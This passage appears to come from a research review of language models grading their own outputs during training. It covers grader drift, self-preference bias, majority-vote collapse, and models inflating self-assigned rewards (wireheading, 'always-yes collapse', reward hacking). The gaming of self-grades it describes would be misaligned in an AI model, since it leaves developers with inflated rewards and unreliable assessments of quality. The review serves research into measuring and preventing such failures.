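The frozen grader had missed this problem. One of its seven guidelines was efficiency in cost and effort, and it rated the plans as more efficient as training went on. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers used to monitor progress, rated them as less efficient. The experts' view of feasibility supports Claude's rating. Freezing the grader kept its standard from drifting, but the standard was wrong about efficiency from the start.

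The overall grades also diverged. The self-assigned score rose throughout training, but Claude's score stopped rising with it after about step 120. Goel and colleagues noticed that later plans contained more superfluous details, which may have inflated the self-assigned score. They therefore used the model from step 100 for their main results, so the experts judged a checkpoint chosen with the help of a stronger grader. Yuan and colleagues had similarly used Claude 2 to help decide when to stop training. Goel and colleagues point out that a company training the most capable model would need human experts to choose when to stop.

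At step 100, the gains held when stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) graded the plans. The trained models beat the original on plans for machine learning, medicine and recent papers in eight quantitative subjects. The paper gives the relative improvement as 10–15% in its results and 12–22% in its abstract. A model trained only on medical goals also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, which suggests that it had learned something general about writing plans.

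However, these three graders weren't fully independent of the training. They used the same rubrics and grading method as the frozen copy, and Claude had filtered the rubrics and helped choose when to stop training. Their agreement with the experts was modest, at 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They are more useful for comparing averages over many plans than for judging a single plan. There was no expert comparison for medicine, where a bad plan could do the most harm.

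The benefit of a stronger grader during training is less clear. When Qwen3-4B trained with a grader of its own size, the score Claude gave it rose from 12.0% to 21.7%. With the 30-billion-parameter grader, it rose to 23.3%. The researchers credit the better grader for the difference, but that run also lasted 200 steps instead of 100. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model had a larger effect, raising the score to 29.7%. The researchers read some of these plans and found no obvious reward hacking.

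## Can a model learn anything from its own grades?

There is a simple argument that self-grading can't work:

1. The model computes its grades from what its weights already contain.
2. Training on those grades therefore adds no information about the world.
3. So the model can't improve.

The systems in the previous section don't refute this argument, because its first premise doesn't hold for them. Each had outside help, such as human rankings or published papers. But suppose a developer removes all such help, so that the premise does hold.

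The second premise is then also correct in one sense. It follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't increase what they reveal about anything else. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts the theorem but points out that further computation can make existing information easier to use. For example, the number 8,051 fully determines its prime factors, so a note listing them as 83 and 97 adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it would still help anyone who needed the factors. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of mathematicians, who derive new results from axioms without external information. It also mentions AlphaZero, a program that learned strong strategies by playing games against itself. That comparison is weaker because the rules of the game determined who won,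 and no similar rules determine which landlord email is better.

A model can improve from its own grades without learning anything new. It picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. If it grades the correct answers higher, training on those grades can make correct answers more frequent.

### How good does the grader have to be?

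Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then grades its own answers, and the developer trains it on those it accepts. The result depends on how often it accepts right and wrong answers:

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | What passes | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 36 right, 18 wrong | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 36 right, 54 wrong | 40% |
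| 60% | 90% | 24 right, 54 wrong | 31% |

If the model learns to produce answers like the accepted ones, it improves in the first case, stays the same in the second and gets worse in the third. Grading multiplies the odds of a right answer by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. In the first case the odds go from 2:3 to 2:1, because 90% is three times 30%. For the model to improve, the true-positive rate must exceed the false-positive rate on the model's own outputs. Even a very lenient grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones raises the share of right answers from 40% to 50%.

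The condition has to hold on individual questions, and an average across questions can hide a failure. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on an easy question and 20% of the time on a hard one. The grader accepts every answer to the easy question and a random 10% of answers to the hard one. If both questions get the same number of answers, it accepts 82% of right answers and 28% of wrong ones overall, which looks excellent. But on each question it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts can't make the model more accurate on either.

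Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same condition for GRPO. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer to a prompt, it changes during training as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $J$ is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and a noisier grader only makes this slower. When $J$ is negative, they take over. The researchers tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs and corrupting the rewards by controlled amounts. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

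The formula also gives no change when the model never produces a right answer, because $p$ is then 1 and there is nothing to reinforce. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) similarly argues that a model's self-generated data are useful only if they are neither too simple nor too hard for it.

The prediction that noise only slows learning depends on the two rates staying above that threshold. Real graders tend to repeat their mistakes. If all 18 wrong answers that passed in the first case cite the fourteen-day law, that mistake grows from 18% of the model's answers to 33%. The grader will probably keep accepting it, so the false-positive rate can rise during training even if the grader never changes.

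### When is checking easier than answering?

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much models could gain this way. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after the model has filtered them, minus their accuracy before. In the first case above, it is 67 − 40, or 27 percentage points. A positive gap helps only if training reproduces the quality of the filtered answers, which the researchers say it usually does.

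They sampled 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model grade its own answers. On maths problems, medium-sized and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before grading. The smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every grading method, although they solved some of the problems. As a share of the room left for improvement, the gap grew with the computation used to train the model.

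Two other tasks show why the gap depends on more than the size of the model. One is a set of factual questions, Natural Questions, and the other is Sudoku on a 4-by-4 grid:

| Qwen2 model | Facts: accuracy | Facts: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

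A model that can't give the date a treaty was signed can't pick out the right date either, so it gains almost nothing from grading its own answers. This fits the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose self-graded model got slightly worse on the same set of factual questions. Whether the landlord's law exists is a question of this kind. A finished Sudoku is easy to check in principle, but only the largest models could do it reliably enough to benefit. Filtering nearly tripled the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model.

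Gains on maths also ran out quickly. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, grading and training, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to be right on one attempt but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts, apparently because they had lost some rare correct answers that they couldn't recognise. Part of the early improvement in the two smaller models came from learning to put answers in the required format, not from better maths.

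Self-grading can keep working for longer on a task where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B, already trained to follow instructions, rose from above 60% accuracy to above 80% by training on its own checks. In runs with models that hadn't had such training, the checks became less accurate around step 200, as the policy tried to exploit them, and then recovered. The smaller of these models succeeded with only one of two grading prompts. The paper classes this as an external reward, but it is still useful self-grading because the model did the checking itself.

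### Sharpening what the model already prefers

If self-grading adds no information, its benefit must come from something the model already has. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) describe this as "hidden knowledge" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They call extracting it "sharpening", which means shifting probability towards the answers the model itself scores highest.

Their theory uses a very simple score, the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. A model can need training to give its own most probable answer because it writes one token at a time, and the likeliest next token doesn't always lead there. Suppose it starts the landlord email with "Under" 60% of the time and with "The" 40% of the time. After "Under" it has many possible continuations, none with more than a 30% chance, while after "The" it writes one particular email 90% of the time. That email has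 a probability of 36%, and no email starting with "Under" has more than 18%. But a model that always picks the likeliest next token starts with "Under", so it never writes the most probable email.

Huang and colleagues prove that training can achieve sharpening under certain conditions. The network must be able to represent the sharpened behaviour, and the original model must sometimes produce its own best-scoring answer. If that answer comes up once in 100 attempts, the method needs on the order of 100 attempts to find it, and in the worst case no method that only samples and scores answers can avoid this. A reinforcement learning version also needs the best-scoring answer to be clearly more probable than the runner-up.

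None of this guarantees that the most probable answer is a good one, so the idea has to be tested. The researchers had Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, write 50 answers to each question and trained it on the most probable one. Accuracy rose in relative terms by 19% on a set of hard maths problems, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school maths, compared with always picking the most likely next token. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had already looked promising and reported the best point in each training run. In other tests, choosing the most probable of many answers sometimes lowered accuracy. With GPT-3.5 on school maths, this method favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning.

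### What the 2026 guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the theory to repeated rounds, in which each new model supplies the rewards for the next. They present it as an explanation of systems like that of Yuan and colleagues, but their reward is again the model's own log-probability, and no model writes a judgment. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, they bound the share of prompts on which the final model $\pi_T$ is still unsure of its own top answer $y_T^*$:

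$$\Pr\bigl[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\bigr]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\right)$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is large if the starting model is unsure of its top answers. The theory assumes that the network can represent the best model for each round. It also assumes that, in every round, the top answer has probability at least $c$ and leads the runner-up by at least $\gamma$ in log-probability.

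The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. That conclusion seems too strong. Their definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the term that remains, $\sqrt{1/(nc)}$, which is also large when the starting model is very unsure.

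A more basic limitation is that the formula doesn't refer to correct answers. It bounds how often the model is uncertain, so a model that cites the fourteen-day law with near certainty meets this standard.

It is also unclear whether a theory about probabilities applies to written grades. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of preferences from the same model, a Mistral-7B trained using the method of Yuan and colleagues. One set came from the model's written scores, and the other from how much more probable DPO training had made each answer. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

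### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Developers can also skip the written grade and reward the model for agreeing with itself. The model answers a maths question several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. This rewards all the correct attempts and no others when the most common answer is right, but gives every correct attempt 0 when it is wrong.

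He and colleagues prove that, on a single question, such training converges on the initial majority answer, provided that the majority answer never changes and each step makes it more probable. For example, if the right answer starts at 40% and no other answer exceeds 25%, training moves the model's accuracy towards 100%, but if one wrong answer starts at 45%, accuracy falls towards zero. The researchers also used a related reward for certainty to train a model on each of 25 questions separately. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them.

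On a large set of questions, the same training helps at first and then does harm. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. Rewards based on majority votes initially worked at least as well as rewards based on the known answers. Then accuracy fell, even as the model's answers to each question agreed with one another more and more. Careful tuning only delayed the decline, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

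Over 600 steps, training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. In another run, the researchers trained the model on 32 problems for which nearly all of its initial majority answers were wrong. The model became more certain of these wrong answers but still improved on two maths competitions. Training on one question evidently changes the answers to others, which a theory that considers each question separately can't explain.

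### Why more questions can make it worse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the effect of the number of problems. The model answers every question with the same weights, so some updates push all the answers in the same direction. In a set of yes-or-no questions whose majority answers are split equally between "yes" and "no", an update may by chance make "yes" slightly more probable everywhere. While the model is still undecided on many questions, this tilts more votes towards "yes", which strengthens the push. The push stops growing once the model is confident on the individual questions. With $N$ questions, each gets only $1/N$ of the training, so the model takes longer to become confident on a larger set, and the push has more time to grow.

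Ding calculates the number of questions above which the model collapses:

$$N_c\simeq\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random push, and $\lambda$ is how strongly a shared change moves each answer. $F(a)$ is the pull towards the majority answer at the model's initial confidence $a$, and $F^*$ is the maximum of that pull. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the safe number of questions to about a quarter.

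A model can collapse even when most of its initial majorities are right. In one set of simulations, the initial majority was right on 80% of the questions, and accuracy stayed near 80% as long as the number of questions was below a threshold of about 536. Above that threshold, the model came to give the same answer to every question, so accuracy fell to 50% while the reward rose almost to its maximum. Simulated models that started out confident enough never collapsed.

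Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to pick which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. A version designed to cancel any shared push never collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared push back, almost every run collapsed. This supports the proposed cause, but the theory predicted poorly which networks would collapse. One network started out so confident that the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared push, yet it collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding didn't test a pretrained language model, so the explanation for the threshold that He and colleagues found is still a hypothesis.

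To stop the network from giving the same answer to everything, Ding rewarded it for keeping its "yes" and "no" answers balanced. This worked, but the network's accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on a balanced pattern of answers unrelated to the sums.

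## Do models favour their own outputs?

Self-grading improves a model only if the model accepts its right answers more often than its wrong ones. A habit of favouring its own writing could upset this, and it would also distort any comparison with another model's answers. Studies of this habit seem to disagree, partly because they measure three different things. Suppose a model judges two emails to the landlord, one its own and one by another model:

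- It shows self-preference if it picks its own email, which may really be the better one.
- It shows self-recognition if it can tell which email it wrote.
- It shows harmful self-preference if it picks its own email although the other is better, for example because it believes in the fourteen-day law that its own email cites.

A model can prefer its own email without recognising it, simply because the email has the tone that the model rewards in any email.

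### Recognising a text and preferring it

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, suggested that models prefer their own texts because they recognise them. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. They showed each model pairs of summaries and asked which was better and, separately, which it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

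The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. Examples from 500 articles raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, in a nearly linear relationship. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as judging the length or vowel count of summaries, fell on the same line.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. Both scores measure how confident a model is in its choice, and the training made the models more confident in general. If a model already tended to choose its own summary on both questions, extra confidence alone would raise both scores.

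Later studies found much weaker self-recognition. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked to name which of ten models wrote a text did little better than chance, and most of them rarely said that a text was their own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models looking for their own answer chose the one that seemed best. In that case, preference produces the apparent recognition, not the reverse.

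Telling a model that it wrote something can change the grade it gives. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200. All ten models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels saying who had made each selection, the models showed no overall preference for their own, after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and grader strictness and excluded two graders whose scores barely varied. With labels, a selection scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it the grader's own than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. False labels had the same effect as true ones. Developers who use self-grading should therefore probably not tell the grader whose answer it is reading.

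### Do graders reward predictable text?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a rival explanation, that graders favour text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Predictability is usually measured by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens of a text. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because it generated the text by picking tokens to which it assigned high probability.

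One study used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other chatbot's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested, three of which undervalued their own answers. In one conversation, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 simply gave the list. GPT-4 preferred its own answer, although people had chosen GPT-3.5's.

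Four of the six open models in the study favoured predictable answers more than people did, largely regardless of who had written them. However, the researchers couldn't measure how predictable the answers were to GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether graders from four families of open models favour answers from their own family. No grader judged its own answers. Qwen answers won 62.0% of their comparisons when a Qwen model was the grader and 54.4% on average with the other three graders, counting ties as half a win. Across the four families, this advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing the Qwen grader's win rates for Qwen answers and other answers would have roughly doubled Qwen's apparent advantage, because the Qwen answers were the best in the study.

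On average, graders assigned each token in text from their own family about twice the probability they assigned a token in text from another family. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for this, their estimate of the family effect shrank by 61%. Predictability therefore seems to account for much of the preference but not all, though a statistical adjustment can't establish the cause. Predictability may also matter more for large models. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models predict the next token with more certainty when reading their own text than when reading another model's. This difference was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

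A grader can also favour the content of its own answers. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), changing the word choice in a pair of answers made DeepSeek-V3 less likely to prefer its own wrong answer. Paraphrasing the answers to remove more of the style had the opposite effect. According to the paper, the grader can still favour the answer that agrees with its own opinion. A model that believes in the fourteen-day law will probably approve an email that cites it, whatever the wording.

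### When the model's own answer is better

A strong model has good reason to prefer its own answers, because they are often right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on maths, factual and coding questions with known answers. Models that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate graders. When only one of two maths answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was right 96.6% of the time.

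But when Qwen2.5-72B's maths answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it preferred its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model's answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose it is right on 96 of 100 questions, and prefers its own answer on 95 of those 96 and on 3 of the other 4. Then it is right in 95 of the 98 cases where it prefers its own answer, or 97%, but it has missed three quarters of its own mistakes.

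The 86% may not reflect favouritism either, because a model probably also struggles to grade the questions it answers wrongly. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader votes for the substitute just as often, its votes reflect uncertainty about the question.

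In Roytburg and colleagues' maths test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1% of the vote on average and other models' wrong answers 34.1%. This 20-point gap looks like real self-preference, though it comes from only 20 questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave other models' wrong answers slightly more support than its own. Across all the experiments, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method measured. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated Panickssery and colleagues' news experiment and found that GPT-4 gave more support to other models' inferior summaries than to its own.

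Removing the effect of uncertainty makes sense for a developer who wants to rank several models fairly. It matters less in self-grading, because a reward for a wrong answer reinforces that answer whether the grader favoured its own output or was just uncertain.

### How often graders pass their own failures

Comparisons leave a grader a lot of freedom to decide what counts as better. A rubric leaves less, especially if its criteria are purely factual, so developers might expect it to prevent self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with a ratio:

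$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the grader passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A failure is a criterion that an answer doesn't meet, and unrelated models are those outside the grader's family. If a grader wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of unrelated models' failures, its ratio is 6/4, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the grader is equally lenient with its own answers and those of unrelated models, and a ratio below 1 means it is stricter with its own.

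Twelve models wrote answers, then graded their own and each other's, one criterion at a time. On IFEval, a program can check whether each answer followed the instructions. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the criteria came from 5,685 tests, and the grader had to decide whether a program passes each one. HealthBench has no such ground truth, so the reference was a majority vote of five models.

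| Grader | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
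| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |

Eleven of the twelve ratios on IFEval are above 1, but only those of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B are clearly above it. GPT-5 failed just 32 criteria there, so its ratio of 1.47 could easily be due to chance. The evidence on LiveCodeBench is much stronger, with eight graders' ratios clearly above 1.

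GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20 on LiveCodeBench even though it was the most accurate of the twelve graders, at 97%. It wrongly passed 128 of its own programs' 337 failures, or 38%, compared with 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. Those 128 mistakes had little effect on its accuracy, which covers every verdict, because GPT-5's programs passed most of their tests and the mistakes were only about 2% of its verdicts on its own code.

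GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it is so good at catching other models' failures. A low ratio doesn't make a model safe to use for self-grading. Llama 4 Scout's ratio was only 1.17, but it passed 79% of its own failures, far more than GPT-5 did, and 68% of unrelated models' failures. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B had a ratio of 1.03 because it passed nearly everything, including 141 of its own 143 failures.

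GPT-5's mistakes might also be subtler than those of weaker models, and therefore harder for any grader to catch. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was then between about 5 and 12, depending on the other model, so difficulty may explain part of the result but not all.

They also tested both older explanations, recognition and predictability, on the nine open models. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the grader identified as its own and 0.72 for its other outputs, which supports a link with recognition. But a grader may claim a program as its own because the program looks correct, as Davidson and colleagues' result suggests. Predictability was a weaker explanation, since the ratio was still 1.48 among the programs that graders found most predictable.

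The preference extended to related models. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio was 8.95 for GPT-5's programs, higher than the 5.97 for its own. This may be because the two OpenAI models make similar mistakes, since GPT-OSS-120B recognising its own work can't explain it.

### Grading without known answers

The HealthBench results are more mixed. Four graders were stricter with their own answers, with ratios clearly below 1, including Llama 4 Maverick at 0.71. Some graders' ratios depend on which other models are in the comparison. When Pombal and colleagues compared each grader only with models whose answers were of similar quality, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.13 and Qwen3 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95, while Maverick's stayed at 0.71.

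Self-preference can be large enough to change which model scores higher. Adjusted for each grader's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B's score for itself was nearly 11 points too high on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5's was between 4 and 5 points too high. Gemma's excess probably isn't all self-preference, because the Llama and smaller Qwen graders also overrated it by 3 to 5 points. GPT-5's excess is easier to attribute to self-preference, since most other graders underrated its answers.

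These HealthBench figures use the five models' vote as the reference. Each grader's family has a member among the voters, so the vote may share some of the grader's bias and hide it. When the researchers removed the grader's own family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26. But the vote can also be wrong. GPT-5 did about as well as the voters on HealthBench's own test of graders, so it may sometimes have been right to credit its own outputs when the voters did not.

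In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in newer models. Eight models from four families answered 620 medical questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked the eight anonymous answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

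Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers 0.97 places higher than the other graders did, which is close to the maximum possible because they already put those answers at about second place on average. Scores alone can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other graders did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra may score every model's answers strictly.

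Removing the scoring criteria left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 places, and showing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09. Labels had a clear effect in the study by Chae and colleagues, perhaps because they told the grader directly that a selection was its own, whereas a grader that reads "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not connect the name with itself. Ansari and colleagues haven't finished their physician review, so it is unclear how often models were right to rank their own answers higher.

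### Comparisons, committees and reasoning

The strength of the bias depends on the grading method. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference when graders compared two answers than when they applied a rubric or gave each answer a score. They suggest that a grader can identify its own answer more easily when it is shown next to another model's. Rubrics had no clear advantage over a single score. To save money, they left GPT-5 and the Claude models out of this comparison, so it doesn't cover the grader with the largest ratio. If the finding holds more widely, it matters most for DPO, which needs a preferred answer in every pair.

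A committee of graders helps somewhat. Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs fell from 1.78 to 1.29. The ratio for GPT-5's fell from 20.15 to 4.18, so the committee was still about four times as likely to pass GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so at least two other members must have wrongly passed each of those failures. On IFEval, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

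The paper concludes that a committee reduces the bias mainly because its members are accurate, but the analysis behind this is weak. It covers 2,497 possible committees but averages the members' individual ratios instead of measuring their joint verdicts. That average actually rises with the members' accuracy.

Evidence on whether reasoning helps is also mixed. Chen and colleagues found that graders preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and least often when they reasoned at length. Roytburg and colleagues, using the control for uncertainty, found no consistent benefit, and reasoning made some Qwen models more biased. On IFEval, more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% at its default setting to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The ratio can rise even when a grader catches more of its own failures, if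 it improves faster at catching other models' failures.

None of these experiments used the verdicts to train the model that wrote the answers. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking but leave testing this to future work. In GRPO, the effect depends on whether the grader favours some of the policy's answers more than others, and one of their results suggests that it might. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each grader's own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. On HealthBench, it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10.

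## What happens when training also changes the grader?

When the model being trained grades its own answers, each update can change how it grades as well as how it answers. The reward can therefore rise because the emails get better or because the grading gets more lenient.

### Two ways to raise the reward

Suppose the landlord email ends "Please fix this soon", and the grader marks it down for not setting a date. The policy can earn the missing points by learning to write "by Friday". If the policy and the grader share weights, it can also earn them if training makes the grader accept "soon" as a date. The direction that raises the average grade fastest has a separate term for each route:

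$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\bigr]$$

When the same weights $\theta$ write and grade the answers, the gradient of the expected grade has two terms: $$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) R_\theta(y) = \sum_y R_\theta(y) \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \nabla_\theta R_\theta(y).$$ Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y$, and $R_\theta(y)$ is the grade it gives that answer. The first term makes highly graded answers more probable. The second raises the grades of answers the model already writes. With a frozen grader, the second term is zero because the grades don't depend on $\theta$. With shared weights, both terms increase the reward, so an algorithm that follows the full gradient can raise the grades without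 improving the answers.

Standard GRPO treats each grade as a fixed number and adjusts only the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Training still changes the grader's weights, but only as a side effect, and doesn't push the grader directly towards leniency. The risk of leniency is greater when training also reinforces the tokens of the verdict. *EDIT* (2026), which trains a model to mark biology answers, avoids a similar problem by using a frozen copy to measure the model's belief about each mark. Without the frozen copy, training could lower a penalty by changing the measurement instead of the marking.

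A developer can distinguish this drift from self-preference by keeping a set of old emails and grading them again later. If a frozen copy of the model overrates the emails, it will do so by about the same amount each time, so a rise in their average grade from 6 to 8 means the grader has changed.

### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested an extreme case. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each completed a task and then graded their own answer from 0 to 1. The grade was the reward, and training reinforced the tokens of both the answer and the grade. A grade of 1 therefore always brought a higher reward than an accurate lower grade, however bad the answer was. In a comparison condition, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure.

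When Llama was trained on its own grades to write one-sentence news summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. Models trained on the quality measure instead reached a quality of about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the gap appeared without any incentive to inflate grades. Some of the gap may come from the quality measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score.

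Inflation was much smaller, at about 0.20, when the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. Inflated grades didn't always stop a model from learning the task, since Mistral still got 75% of single-digit sums right.

### A grader that says yes to everything

The Soft-SVeRL experiments by Dash and colleagues are closer to real training. Command R7B wrote answers and graded them against DeepSeek-R1's checklists, using the same weights for both. Without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400.

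The paper calls this "always-yes collapse", in which the grader accepts nearly every item for nearly every answer. Good and bad answers then earn the same reward, so the policy has nothing to learn from. The evidence that the grader became lenient is indirect. The reward rose while the IFEval score fell, which would also happen if the policy had learned to fool an unchanged grader. But when a frozen copy of the initial policy did the grading, the IFEval score was 73.8% after 200 steps, almost the same as at the start. This suggests that the changing grader caused much of the drop, although the frozen run was only half as long as the run with the changing grader.

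Dash and colleagues then added four safeguards:

- The model also trains as a grader on labelled examples. Each consists of a prompt, an answer, a checklist item and the correct verdict, and the model earns a reward for matching that verdict.
- It trains in the same way on replayed examples, which are recent answers of its own. Its own votes supply the labels. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the votes are yes and as unmet if at most 37.5% are. The method discards anything in between.
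- A penalty lowers the share of yes votes on answers that fail at least one item.
- The grader votes several times on each item, which reduces random error.

Replay shows the grader the kinds of mistakes the policy is making now, but it adds no outside information. If all the votes accept a false law, the replayed example trains the grader to accept it again. The thresholds do lean towards strictness, since one yes out of three votes counts as a no and only three out of three counts as a yes.

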